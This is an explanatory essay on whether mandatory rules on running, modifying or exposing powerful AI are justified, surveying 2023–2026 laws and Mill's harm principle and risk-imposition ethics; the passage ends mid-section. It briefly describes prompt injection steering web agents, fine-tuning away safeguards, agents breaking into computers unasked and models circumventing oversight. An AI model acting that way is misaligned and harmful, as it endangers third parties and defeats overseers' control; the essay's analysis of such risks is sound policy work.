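# Justifications for mandatory rules on who may run, modify or expose powerful AI systems

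## What it means to run, modify or expose an AI system, and which rules already bind

Mandatory rules on powerful AI are laws that set conditions on operating an AI system, changing it or opening it to others. These conditions range from filing a form to getting an official's approval, and some laws ban particular uses outright. China, the European Union and three American states have adopted such rules since 2023, while the US federal government has mostly asked companies for promises. Supporters of binding rules usually argue that a system that can help someone build a weapon or break into a hospital's computers endangers people who never had a say in its use. Critics reply that the rules hold back research, restrict speech and give a lot of power to whoever grants permission.

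The strength of either argument depends on what a person does with a system. Using a model privately is very different from posting it for anyone to download, even when the model is the same. The technical terms for these acts therefore matter, and most of them are simple.

### Models, weights and safeguards

A modern AI system is built around a model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text, images or other data and computes an output. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the frontier AI law that California passed that year, uses a broader definition, which covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs "that can influence physical or virtual environments". Text on a screen meets that description once a person or another program acts on it.

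A language model produces text one fragment at a time. The computer turns the input into numbers, puts them through billions of multiplications and additions, and arrives at a probability for every fragment that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the input and starts again. The model weights are the learned numbers used in that arithmetic. Training starts with random weights, then repeatedly has the model predict pieces of an enormous collection of text and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction.

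Training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) takes thousands of specialised chips and weeks or months of computing, and produces a set of files. Copying the files costs almost nothing, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. If the developer puts the files online for anyone to download, the model is called open-weight.

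Fine-tuning is further training that starts from finished weights and uses a much smaller set of examples. It costs a small fraction of the original run. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and declines certain requests, such as those for help with a nerve agent. Other safeguards operate outside the model, including a second program that screens requests and answers, identity checks on customers, and logs that staff can review. Trained refusals are part of the weights, so they are copied along with the files, but whoever holds the files can try to remove them with more training. The screening program and the logs stay on the company's servers and don't cover a copy that runs elsewhere.

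Most people use an AI model without having a copy of its weights. They send requests over the internet to a provider, a company that runs the model on its own machines and returns the output. The provider can keep records, refuse a customer, fix a fault for everyone at once or shut the service down.

On its own, a model only produces output. To make it do things, a programmer connects it to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a program that executes code. Surrounding software checks the output for a request in an agreed format ("open this page"), carries it out and feeds the result back in as new input. When this loop repeats in pursuit of a goal, with the model's output determining each next step, the whole system is an agent. Business Standard's *US AI accord* cites companies' work connecting frontier models to tools and computer environments to explain why a recent American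 agreement singles out models that break into other systems.

### Three acts and four cases

Running a system means operating it on hardware one owns or rents, or directing it through a provider's service. In the first case, the operator alone decides who uses the system, what it records and when it stops, without the developer's involvement. When the system runs through a provider, the user chooses the task, but the provider can refuse or stop it.

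Modifying a system means changing its behaviour or abilities after its first training, by fine-tuning it, removing safeguards or adding tools. Responsibility for knowing what the system does then passes mostly to the person who made the change. The developer's safety tests covered the model before it was changed. Only the person who changed it is in a position to test the new version, and that person may have neither the equipment nor the desire to do so.

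Exposing a system means letting it reach, or be reached by, people and machines outside the operator's control. Exposure comes in degrees. If the operator opens a model to the public, strangers choose its inputs. If the operator connects an agent to the web, the model may treat text on a page it reads as an instruction, which lets whoever wrote the text steer the agent for a while. The operator can still shut the system down, but can't recall messages it has already sent. If the operator publishes the weights, it can no longer shut down every copy, because each person who downloads them has a complete one.

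Running, modifying and exposing a system are overlapping acts. For example, giving a model a web browser both modifies and exposes it. Four cases help to distinguish the acts, and later sections use these cases again.

- Case A: a researcher runs a powerful model on a machine with no network connection. Nobody else uses it, and its output leaves the room only if the researcher carries it out.
- Case B: the researcher gives the same model tools and an internet connection, so that it can run code and send requests to outside computers.
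- Case C: the researcher trains the model's safeguards away with a short fine-tuning run. The machine stays offline, as in case A.
- Case D: the researcher publishes the model's weights, which until then only the developer and a few licensees had held.

"Powerful" means near the frontier, able for example to give serious help with finding and exploiting software flaws. Unless stated otherwise, the researcher is competent, means no harm, and did not develop the model. Cases A and B differ only in what the system can reach, and A and C only in what it will do when asked. Case D changes who decides these things, because once the weights are public, any number of people can set up their own version of A, B or C, and the researcher cannot recall any of the copies.

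### What counts as a rule

People use the word "rule" for instruments of very different strength. A voluntary commitment is a promise, and breaking it is not in itself unlawful. A disclosure duty lets someone act but requires them to tell the public or an authority about it. Conditions of use go further and prescribe how someone must act, for instance with tested safeguards or an outside auditor, but don't require approval to begin. A prior permission requirement makes the activity unlawful until an authority has approved the person, the system or the act. A ban makes the activity unlawful regardless of precautions.

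These measures differ in what a careful and honest person has to wait for before acting. Under a disclosure duty or a condition of use, they can act once they have done their own part. Under prior permission they must wait for somebody else's decision, and under a ban they may not act at all. The official name of a measure is a poor guide to its type. Current law includes "filings" that work as permissions because officials can hold them back, and clauses that forbid operating without a certain document but amount to a registration requirement.

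### The laws in force or adopted by December 2026

| Law | Applies from | Whom it binds | Act it attaches to | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Providers of such models, with extra duties for the most capable | Placing a model on the EU market | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content; for the most capable also testing, risk mitigation, security and incident reports |
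| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of frontier models, with most duties on large ones | Making a model available to others; also the developer's internal use | Published safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Developing and deploying frontier models | Registration, published safety practices, incident reports |
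| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | As in California | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | Filed disclosure statement, incident reports within 72 hours, safety framework, yearly independent audit |
| China's Interim Measures for generative AI services | August 2023 | Providers of generative services | Offering a service to the public in mainland China | Content and data duties; security assessment and filing for services able to sway public opinion |

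The EU AI Act applies its heavier duties to models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers come under the Act's rules for models when they place a model on the market. Publishing the weights for free can count, although open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from some documentation duties. The Act does not cover research and testing before a model reaches the market. A recital, part of the explanatory text before the articles, also excludes a company that uses its own model purely for internal processes, provided that those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Act prohibits everyone, including users, from some practices, such as manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. It also sets duties for professional users of "high-risk" systems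 in fields like hiring, but these do not yet apply.

California sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and applies most of its duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. According to the text in AGORA, these developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk, which thresholds they use, how they protect unreleased weights and how they respond to incidents. The statute defines catastrophic risk by the number of casualties or dollars of damage from a single incident. Developers must also publish a transparency report, including summaries of their risk assessments, before or when they deploy a new model. Because they can publish the report at the same time as they deploy the model, no official has to read it first. They may redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the full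 version for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Under California's definition, a developer "deploys" a frontier model when it lets outsiders use, change or copy the model, or build it into other programs. This is close to what "expose" means here, and it covers both hosted chatbots and downloadable weights. The law also requires the developer's framework to address risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks, by default every three months.

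New York and Illinois followed the same pattern. Davis Wright Tremaine's law firm briefing *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three statutes substantially harmonised and, in effect, a national standard, because a developer of advanced models is unlikely to avoid all three states. Illinois added a yearly audit by an independent third party, which neither of the other states requires, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Under the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and developer may have no financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving the report.

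An audit of this sort binds the developer, but largely to standards the developer sets itself. The auditor checks whether the company has met the Act's requirements, and the main one is that it write a framework and follow it. A developer that sets modest thresholds and keeps to them can pass.

Section 18 of the same bill imposes a disclosure duty, though it is worded like a licensing requirement. From January 2027, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file and a fee paid. The statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contact persons, and the section gives the agency no power to reject a complete one. The penalty is $1,000 for each day without a filing. Larger penalties apply to failures such as a missing audit or an unreported incident, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3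 million for later ones. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these larger penalties, and the Act gives injured people no claim of their own.

China's generative AI rules impose a filing requirement that is stricter than its name suggests. Article 17 requires providers whose services can shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration reviews the submission before it lists the service, so a provider has to wait for an official decision, which makes the filing close to prior permission. Article 2 expressly exempts companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering a service to the public in mainland China, so on the face of the text, the filing duty does not cover internal research.

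### What the US federal government asks for

Congress has passed nothing comparable. In October 2026 it was still considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill on internal risk management and third-party evaluation, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Meanwhile, the federal government relies mainly on two voluntary instruments.

President Trump signed the earlier one, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the full text in the Federal Register, deals mostly with the defence of government computers. Section 3, on new models, directs agencies to build a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyber operations, and has the director of the National Security Agency decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Developers may then voluntarily give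 the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. This disclaimer limits how officials can interpret section 3, but it does not stop Congress from enacting a licensing requirement. The listed activities also do not include running or modifying an existing model.

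The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the criteria are too narrow. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that the administration did not plan to publish the resulting framework and that it appeared to leave out open-weight models, which would mean it did not cover case D. The administration has also taken at least one mandatory measure, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service.

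The second instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, a single page that the president signed with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes it at length. Each company commits to monitoring its models in training and deployment for dangerous abilities and to making sure they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team is to check that these controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator is also to assess them, and a board committee is to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. According to the Accord, turning these steps into law "may make sense" as the technology develops. According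 to Business Standard, the Accord names no common auditor and no testing method.

The Accord gained deadlines later, when officials met the six signatories on 3 December (with SpaceX now in xAI's place) and the White House announced what they had agreed (CNA, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim to have" an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The deadlines make the Accord easier to check, because an outsider can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. The Accord is still not binding, however, and the White House announced no penalty for missing a deadline.

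The officials at that meeting belonged to the Super Intelligence task force, as The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) calls it. According to Crowell & Moring, the president announced an interagency "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report is due about 1 February 2027. The press had reported no sign of it by early December. The Justice Department set up a body with nearly the same name in November, but its job is to pursue hostile states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who abuse the technology, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

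### Whom the rules reach in the four cases

Most of these laws bind the companies that develop models or offer them to the public. Few bind the people who run them.

None of the five laws in the table applies to the researcher in case A. California and Illinois define a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model with the required amount of computing power, and the researcher has trained nothing. The researcher has also put nothing on the EU market and offered nothing to the Chinese public. If the researcher did the same work for a large developer, California's duties on internal use would apply to the employer. From January 2027, so would the Illinois filing rule, because it covers operating a model as well as deploying it.

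Connecting the model to the internet, as in case B, changes nothing under the three state statutes. Ordinary criminal law might apply, but only once something has gone wrong. Under Section 4 of Executive Order 14409, the Attorney General must give priority to existing offences, including computer and wire fraud, when someone uses AI to enter or damage a computer without authorisation. These offences fit a person who sends an agent to break in, but they fit less well when an agent breaks in unasked, because the federal computer-crime statute generally requires that the accused acted knowingly or intentionally.

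In case C, the researcher would probably have no duties in California or Illinois either. Both states require a new transparency report for a substantially modified model, but only from frontier developers. Both count fine-tuning towards the computing threshold for frontier developers, but someone who strips the safeguards from another company's model in a short training run uses far too little computing to reach it. The EU, by contrast, treats anyone who modifies a model heavily enough as a provider too.

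The laws apply most directly to publication (case D), provided the developer is the one who publishes. California then requires the same transparency report as for a hosted service, but the statute does not require the developer to withhold the weights. A researcher who posts someone else's weights may breach a licence or trade secret law, but California does not require a report from them. The state's legislature foresaw some of this, finding in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". But that finding covers only developers, not people who run, alter or connect models that others have trained.

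## Harm to others and harm to oneself

Whether a legislature may extend the rules to people who run or alter other companies' models depends on what justifies restricting anyone. The best-known liberal answer is the harm principle, which the English philosopher John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* (1859). It holds that society may coerce a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own physical or moral good.

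### What counts as harm

Mill never defined harm. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg defined it as a setback to someone's interests that results from another person's wrongful act or omission, in *Harm to Others* (1984), the first of his four volumes on the moral limits of criminal law. Your interests are the things you have a stake in, such as your health or your savings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* explains that requiring a wrong excludes setbacks such as losing a tennis match or going bankrupt because a rival sells a better product.

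If someone carelessly releases an AI agent that encrypts a hospital's records, and the staff have to cancel operations, the patients have suffered harm in Feinberg's sense. An illustrator who loses her commissions to a competitor who uses an image model may be worse off than many victims of theft, but Feinberg doesn't count her loss as harm because nobody has wronged her.

Mill reaches almost the same result. He thinks society should step in on behalf of people who fail a competitive examination or can't get into an overcrowded profession only if the winners used fraud, treachery or force. The political philosopher Ben Saunders, in *J.S. Mill and Market Harms*, argues that Mill regarded market losses as harms, which a state could in principle prevent, but thought it better policy not to. On that reading, a government could restrict AI to protect illustrators without breaking Mill's principle,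 provided the restriction did more good than leaving the market alone. Under Feinberg's definition, the restriction would need a different justification.

Offence is separate from harm. Some people find it repellent that a neighbour spends his evenings with an AI companion. According to The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire*, Mill wouldn't count their disapproval as even a slight harm to weigh against the neighbour's freedom. Feinberg accepted serious offence as a ground for criminal law, but as a second principle alongside harm. The case for rules on powerful AI doesn't need to appeal to offence.

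One part of Feinberg's account fits AI awkwardly. In a separate essay, Feinberg writes that only human beings can "invade" an interest, while nature and bad luck can block or defeat it. When an AI agent breaks into a computer without being asked to, no human being chose the break-in. The result is then a harm in the legal sense only if a person did something wrong earlier, such as connecting the agent to the internet with no limits on what it could reach.

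Neither Mill nor Feinberg thinks the law must intervene wherever there is harm. Mill says that only damage to others, or the probability of it, can justify interference, but warns that it does not always do so. Feinberg calls the prevention of harm a good reason for a criminal law if the law would be effective and there is probably no equally effective means "at no greater cost to other values", but other reasons can outweigh a good reason.

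### Mill on the sale of poison

In chapter 5 of *On Liberty*, Mill asks how far the state may restrict the sale of poison, which has honest uses as well as murderous ones. He accepts that governments may take precautions before anyone commits a crime, but he thinks they can abuse this power far more easily than the power to punish, because officials can fairly describe almost any freedom as making some crime easier. If people bought poison only to commit murder, the state could ban it. Because poison has other uses, a restriction aimed at murderers also affects everyone else who wants to buy it, and Mill objects on behalf of buyers rather than sellers.

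Mill then considers how much each possible rule would burden an honest buyer. A warning label is no burden, since no buyer could want not to know that the bottle is dangerous. Mill rejects requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because it would make poison always expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate purposes. He accepts a register in which the seller records the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the exact quality and quantity of the poison, and the buyer's stated purpose. If the buyer has no prescription, the law might also require a witness. Mill takes the idea from Jeremy Bentham, who called it "preappointed evidence", and compares it to the signatures and witnesses that make a contract hard to fake. The register takes an honest buyer a few minutes, and although a murderer can still buy the poison, he can't easily use it without being detected.

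An identity check for access to a powerful model can work in much the same way. The provider asks a new customer for proof of identity and a description of the intended work, keeps both on file and opens the account. The check is then only a condition of use. If an authority had to approve each customer's purpose first, the check would be closer to the doctor's certificate, and a student without an institution to support her application might never get access.

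The most obvious limit of the comparison is that model weights can be copied. A buyer uses up poison, so the quantity in the register caps the damage he can do with it. Someone who signed for model weights can keep using them and pass copies to people who never signed. A register therefore suits access through a provider but does little once someone has published the weights (case D).

An AI provider can also log every request, whereas Mill's seller knows about the sale but not what the buyer did at home. Those logs make misuse easier to detect, but they intrude much more on honest customers than a register of sales does, so Mill's view that a register is no real burden doesn't automatically apply to them.

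A register also works mainly by making people afraid of getting caught. It will not deter a hostile state's hackers who are beyond the reach of the police, and if an attack kills thousands, convicting the attacker afterwards does not undo the harm. A register does not help with accidents either. Unlike poison in a bottle, an agent with tools and an internet connection (case B) can act by itself and do damage that its honest, fully identified operator never intended.

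In his remarks on alcohol, Mill accepts two further kinds of restriction. He would let the state license only people of known or vouched-for respectability to sell alcohol for drinking on the premises, and withdraw the licence if the pub repeatedly becomes a source of disorder. He would also place a special restriction on someone already convicted of violence while drunk. But he refuses to limit the number of pubs just to make alcohol harder to get. By analogy, he could more easily have accepted a licence for companies that host powerful models, or a ban on access for a convicted hacker, than a permit for every user. Comparing a hosting company to a pub is reasonable because misuse passes through the company's machines. The comparison doesn't fit someone who publishes a model's weights, because other people can then run the model on their own machines.

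All these measures burden some people who harm nobody, and interpreters disagree about whether Mill's principle allows that. Mark Tunick has recently defended the reading that the law may interfere only with conduct that itself causes harm. On another reading, which goes back to David Lyons, the law may interfere with anyone's conduct if doing so prevents harm. Saunders's *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* argues against Tunick that Mill did not confine interference to the immediate cause of harm. For example, Mill wanted the law to pursue receivers of stolen goods because without them there could be no professional thieves.

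The same article allows for a middle position, in which the law may interfere with anyone whose conduct is part of the chain of events that ends in harm. This version seems the most useful for AI. If a criminal uses published weights in an attack, the person who published them is part of the chain, much as the receiver is, but the researcher in case A, alone with an offline machine, is not. Even the strictest reading has to let the law cover some harmless acts, since the law often has to cover a whole type of conduct that tends to cause harm.

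### The argument in four premises

With this background, the main argument for mandatory rules on powerful AI can be set out as follows.

1. The law may restrict a person to prevent serious harm to others who have not consented.
2. Running, modifying or exposing a powerful AI system can cause such harm.
3. A large enough risk of harm counts, before any harm occurs.
4. No milder measure reduces the risk enough.

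Therefore, a mandatory rule is permissible.

The first premise is Mill's principle, limited to serious harms that the victims haven't agreed to. Few opponents of AI rules reject it outright. They more often argue that the harms are speculative or that a voluntary scheme would be enough, which are objections to the other premises.

Premise 2 is a factual claim that needs separate evidence for each act. Evidence that connected agents break into computers supports a rule for case B but has very little bearing on case A. The word "can" also makes the premise easy to satisfy, since a kitchen knife can kill. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3, which requires the risk to be large enough. Mill allows for risk when he writes of the "probability of damage", but philosophers disagree about whether imposing a risk wrongs anyone if no harm results.

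Premise 4 comes from Feinberg's condition about other means. People who think the White House Accord or lawsuits will make companies behave well enough reject this premise. Whether it is true also depends on which rule is under discussion. If a register of customers would reduce the risk enough, the argument supports a register but not a licence, let alone a ban.

The premises are also incomplete because they establish that milder measures fail, but not that the mandatory rule would succeed. A licensing law that criminals ignore and honest researchers obey could satisfy all four premises and still be a bad law. Feinberg's formula avoids this problem because it depends on whether the prohibition itself would be effective and what drawbacks it would have. A defender of the argument should add requirements on both points. Even then, the argument shows only that a legislature may act, and the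 legislature could still reasonably decide not to.

### Who counts as "others"

Case A seems to affect only the researcher, and Mill would leave such conduct alone. Others could still be harmed if the researcher left with working attack code on a memory stick, or if a burglar copied the weights. Anyone who wants to regulate case A has to identify a specific route to harm like these and show that the risk is real. The obvious remedy is then a rule about that route, such as a duty to store the weights securely, which lets the researcher continue the work.

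One argument for going further comes from Saunders's *Reformulating Mill's Harm Principle*, which points out that Mill's principle limits the reasons for interference and so gives no act complete immunity. Laws can't always separate harmless acts from harmful ones, so they sometimes have to restrict both, if the harm prevented is great enough to warrant the larger loss of liberty. An inspector, for example, can't tell from the street whether a machine is offline. That might justify asking the researcher to report the machine, but it is a weak reason to forbid its use.

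A man might read every warning, let a model choose his investments and lose his own savings. Mill discusses a similar case, in which someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, an officer may seize him and turn him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if he knows of the danger and the harm is not certain, the choice is his, unless he is a child or unable to think clearly. By this standard, the law may require warnings and age limits for the investment model, but may not forbid the man to use it.

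Mill's poison register does not support stricter protection of users from themselves. He aimed it at crimes such as murder and, as The Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive's *John Stuart Mill* notes, did not address whether the state may prevent a competent person's suicide.

The investor's case changes if the provider knew about a serious fault and hid it. Mill requires consent to be free, voluntary and "undeceived", and the investor was deceived. Saunders bases his reformulation on this point, arguing that Mill should have said society may interfere only to prevent non-consensual harm, whoever suffers it. A rule against hiding faults passes that test because it stops a company from harming a customer who never agreed to the risk, even though the customer is a user of the system and not a third party.

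People can also consent to a risk as a group. Say three adults share a house and let an agent manage their money and messages, knowing that it sometimes makes expensive mistakes. Mill extends individual liberty to any number of people who make agreements about matters that concern only themselves, so the three adults may take this risk. Their agreement does not cover a child who lives there, or a friend whose private letters the agent reads.

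A firm is a harder case, because its members are rarely in the same position. The partners may have chosen the system freely, while a junior employee accepted it to keep her job and the customers whose records it handles were never asked. Mill regards rules that protect workers in dangerous occupations as legitimate in principle. Saunders cites Onora O'Neill's point that a person can consent to something without consenting to all that it causes, and suggests that consent may extend only to consequences the person knows about. If so, consent to using a new AI system may not cover many of its effects. Once the firm's agent goes online, it can also affect people who have no connection with the firm and have not consented.

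### Paternalism and national advantage

Paternalism, which restricts competent people for their own good, would justify some of the same rules for a different reason. Feinberg distinguishes soft paternalism, which steps in when a choice isn't really the person's own, from hard paternalism, which overrides an informed choice and which he rejects. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Joseph Raz were more accepting of it, and Hart thought Mill had taken his protests against paternalism to lengths that now seem "fantastic", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A legislator who agrees with Hart can cite protecting users as a second reason for AI rules.

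The two grounds still need to be kept apart because a waiver has a different effect under each. An informed user who signs a waiver has at least a strong case for an exemption from a rule that exists to protect the user, but the waiver is irrelevant if the rule exists to protect other people, such as patients in a hospital that the system might attack.

National advantage is another common reason for controlling AI. A government may restrict access to a model so that a rival state can't catch up. Sometimes the aim is still to prevent harm, as when officials fear that the rival would use the model to attack the power grid. If they only want to keep a commercial lead, the rival's progress harms their country only in the way a better candidate harms someone who loses out in a competitive examination. If officials would want the rule even for a model that could hurt nobody, preventing harm is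 not their main reason.

The harm argument can also require a country to consider harm to foreigners. In *Harm to What Others?*, Saunders (2022) finds Mill ambivalent between two versions of the harm principle. The first allows a society to interfere only in self-defence, so it may not restrict its members to protect outsiders. The second allows it to prevent non-consensual harm to anyone. If a model published in California could help someone attack a hospital in Kenya, only the second version would justify restricting the model to protect the patients. Premise 1 follows this version, since the patients have not consented either.

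### The objection that every act affects others

The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen thought Mill's distinction between acts that concern oneself and acts that concern others was fallacious. He compared it to trying to separate acts that happen in time from acts that happen in space. If he is right, the "harm to others" test does not limit officials, because they can always find some effect on someone. Even the researcher in case A uses electricity, adds to the demand for chips and perhaps neglects his family.

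Mill anticipated the objection in chapter 4 of *On Liberty*. He admits that people who damage themselves often hurt those around them, but he asks whether they have broken a specific duty. A man who can't pay his debts because of his extravagance may deserve punishment for failing his creditors, but not for the extravagance itself, since he would be just as guilty if he had put their money into a prudent investment. Likewise, the law may hold the researcher to his duty to support his children without regulating his use of his computer.

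John Rees, a later defender of Mill, drew attention to the word "interests". Almost anything I do may affect you somehow, but much of it does not affect your interests. Saunders goes further, arguing that the principle would survive even if no act concerned only one person, because it would still protect acts that harm only consenting people from state interference, even when those acts affect them a great deal.

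These replies deal with electricity bills and neglected families, but they may not cover case D. Mill says society can put up with "constructive" injury, which comes from conduct that breaks no specific duty to the public and perceptibly hurts no assignable individual except the agent. When someone publishes weights, nobody can name the future victims, so a critic could argue that the danger is constructive. But Mill also says that a definite risk of damage "either to an individual or to the public" takes a case out of the province of liberty, so victims don't have to be identifiable in advance. The risk to the public is definite enough to count if tests show that a published model gives many people a working means of attack, but a general worry that AI will make people lazy or credulous is not definite enough.

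### A duty to protect life

Mill's principle allows a state to prevent harm to others, and the human-rights version of the argument makes doing so a duty. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires the law to protect everyone's right to life, so a government must do more than refrain from killing people itself. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), a paper on possible legal rights for AI systems, argues that states would keep a responsibility to protect humans from murder or harm by AI, whatever rights those systems gain. It adds that a state may in some cases violate international law if it fails to protect civilians from non-state killers, a group that would probably include AI.

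The small change to premise 1 makes the conclusion much stronger but the argument narrower. If the state must take reasonable steps against serious threats to life, and a mandatory rule is the only step that would reduce the threat enough, then a legislature that declines to pass the rule has failed in a duty. The argument applies most clearly to deaths, and less clearly to stolen data or a day without internet banking. It also leaves governments a choice whenever more than one measure would work, which will often be the case. The researcher also has rights, including, on some proposals, a right to compute.

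Human rights can also be applied to AI systems and their makers. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) proposes that all AI systems should respect negative rights, which protect people from outside interference, starting with widely accepted ones such as the right to life and the protection of property. Developers would train systems to predict which plans might violate these rights and to discard those plans before acting. An adjudicating body would settle disputed cases, and its decisions would also determine the correct answers used in training.

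The proposal is attractive because governments already endorse these rights and because a general standard covers situations that rule-makers did not foresee. Bajgar and Horenovsky acknowledge that parts of their proposal assume future systems that can predict the effects of their actions well. In case C, a person who can train away a model's refusals may also be able to train away its respect for rights, in which case the proposal would also need a rule that binds the person.

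Governments will usually have to decide before they know how serious a threat is. European court rulings on the precautionary principle allow a state to restrict a product even if studies can't establish whether a risk exists or how large it is, as long as real harm to public health is likely if the risk materialises and the measures are objective and non-discriminatory. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the same principle would help states justify restrictions on AI products that could do irreversible damage. This supports a power to act without proof, but a duty to act would need a further argument.

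## Imposing a risk on people who have not agreed to it

According to Premise 3, a large enough risk of harm counts before any harm occurs. Few people would dispute this in cases where the harm later occurs. But most people who run, modify or expose an AI system will hurt nobody, and a rule made in advance restricts them too. A defender of such a rule has to explain what complaint a third party has against someone whose risky act harmed nobody.

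### When nothing happens

Suppose a man puts one bullet into a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the neighbour never finds out. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, points out that no amount of enjoyment on the man's part could justify this. A bystander could have used force to stop him, and a court could punish him. These are the usual signs that someone has infringed a right, although the neighbour was not hurt or frightened.

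Philosophers describe the neighbour's complaint in different ways. According to Finkelstein's *Is risk a harm?*, exposure to a risk in itself makes a person worse off, and he remains worse off even when it is clear that nothing will come of the risk. Another view is that the man wronged his neighbour without harming him. Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* mentions Feinberg's account of wronging, on which one person wrongs another by violating his right without justification or excuse. The second view seems easier to believe, since the neighbour's night went exactly as it would have if the man had stayed at home. It is also enough for premise 3, because Mill already lets society act on the probability of damage.

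A right against every risk seems to rule out all ordinary activities, because almost everything people do imposes some risk. Holm's *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* calls this the "Paralysis Problem". When you make toast, there is a tiny chance, perhaps one in billions, that the toaster starts a fire and kills someone next door, so making toast would infringe your neighbour's right.

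In *Imposing Risks* (1986), the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson discusses a person who turns on a stove and, by a freak accident, causes a neighbour's death. Thomson holds that this person ought not to have caused the death but was permitted to turn on the stove. These claims seem contradictory, because the person caused the death by turning on the stove, but they illustrate that we can judge an act by its result or by what the agent could know beforehand. Legislators writing rules in advance can only base them on what people can know when they act.

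Smith gives two counterexamples to one obvious repair, which is to say that people have a right only against high risks. In the first, the man picks his revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which contains a bullet. The chance of a death falls to about one in 600,000, which is below a threshold of, say, one in 500,000, but his conduct is still outrageous. In the second, which Smith takes from the philosopher David McCarthy, a landowner wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he tips it into a pond that he shares with one neighbour, she has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm. If he tips it into a river, a million people downstream each have a one-in-a-million chance. A threshold between these figures would favour the river, although using the river is far more likely to hurt someone (about 63 per cent, if the individual risks are independent).

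McCarthy accepts that every risk infringes a right, even the risk from making toast, but denies that infringing a right is always wrong. If you urgently need someone else's drug to survive and can't ask them, you may take it. In the same way, you may impose a risk on others if your reasons sufficiently outweigh the burden on them. McCarthy adds in *Morality and Risk* that you then owe them compensation for the risk, which can be a payment made if and only if harm follows. Smith objects that a right can't count for much if a wish for toast is enough to override it.

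If the size of the risk doesn't explain the difference between making toast and playing roulette, intention might. McCarthy, following Thomson, argues that it does, because the man with the revolver means to endanger his neighbour. Smith replies with a man whose toaster is broken and who plays low-risk roulette only because someone has promised him toast in return. This man doesn't want to endanger anyone, but he behaves hardly any better. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick suggested that activities such as driving and mining have a value for society that roulette lacks. Smith doubts this too, because making toast would be just as innocent in a country with few toasters. He proposes distinguishing risk as probability from risk as what would normally happen. Roughly, a house fire from a toaster calls for a special explanation, such as a fault, but a revolver firing when the loaded chamber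 comes up does not.

Philosophers have no agreed formula for when imposing a risk on someone wrongs them, but the examples still help with AI. The researcher in case A, who uses an offline machine, is similar to the person making toast. Publishing a model's weights (case D) is more like the landowner's use of the river, because the risk to each person may be tiny while the chance that somebody suffers is substantial. A rule based only on the risk to each individual would not account for that chance. A researcher who publishes weights usually has better reasons than the landowner, so the benefits of publication also matter.

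### Nozick on compensation and fear

Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is a useful test of the case for rules because a libertarian has strong reason to resist prohibitions. In chapter 4, Nozick asks why the law shouldn't permit any act that crosses another person's boundaries, as long as whoever does it pays full compensation. Full compensation here means enough to leave the victim no worse off than if the act had never happened.

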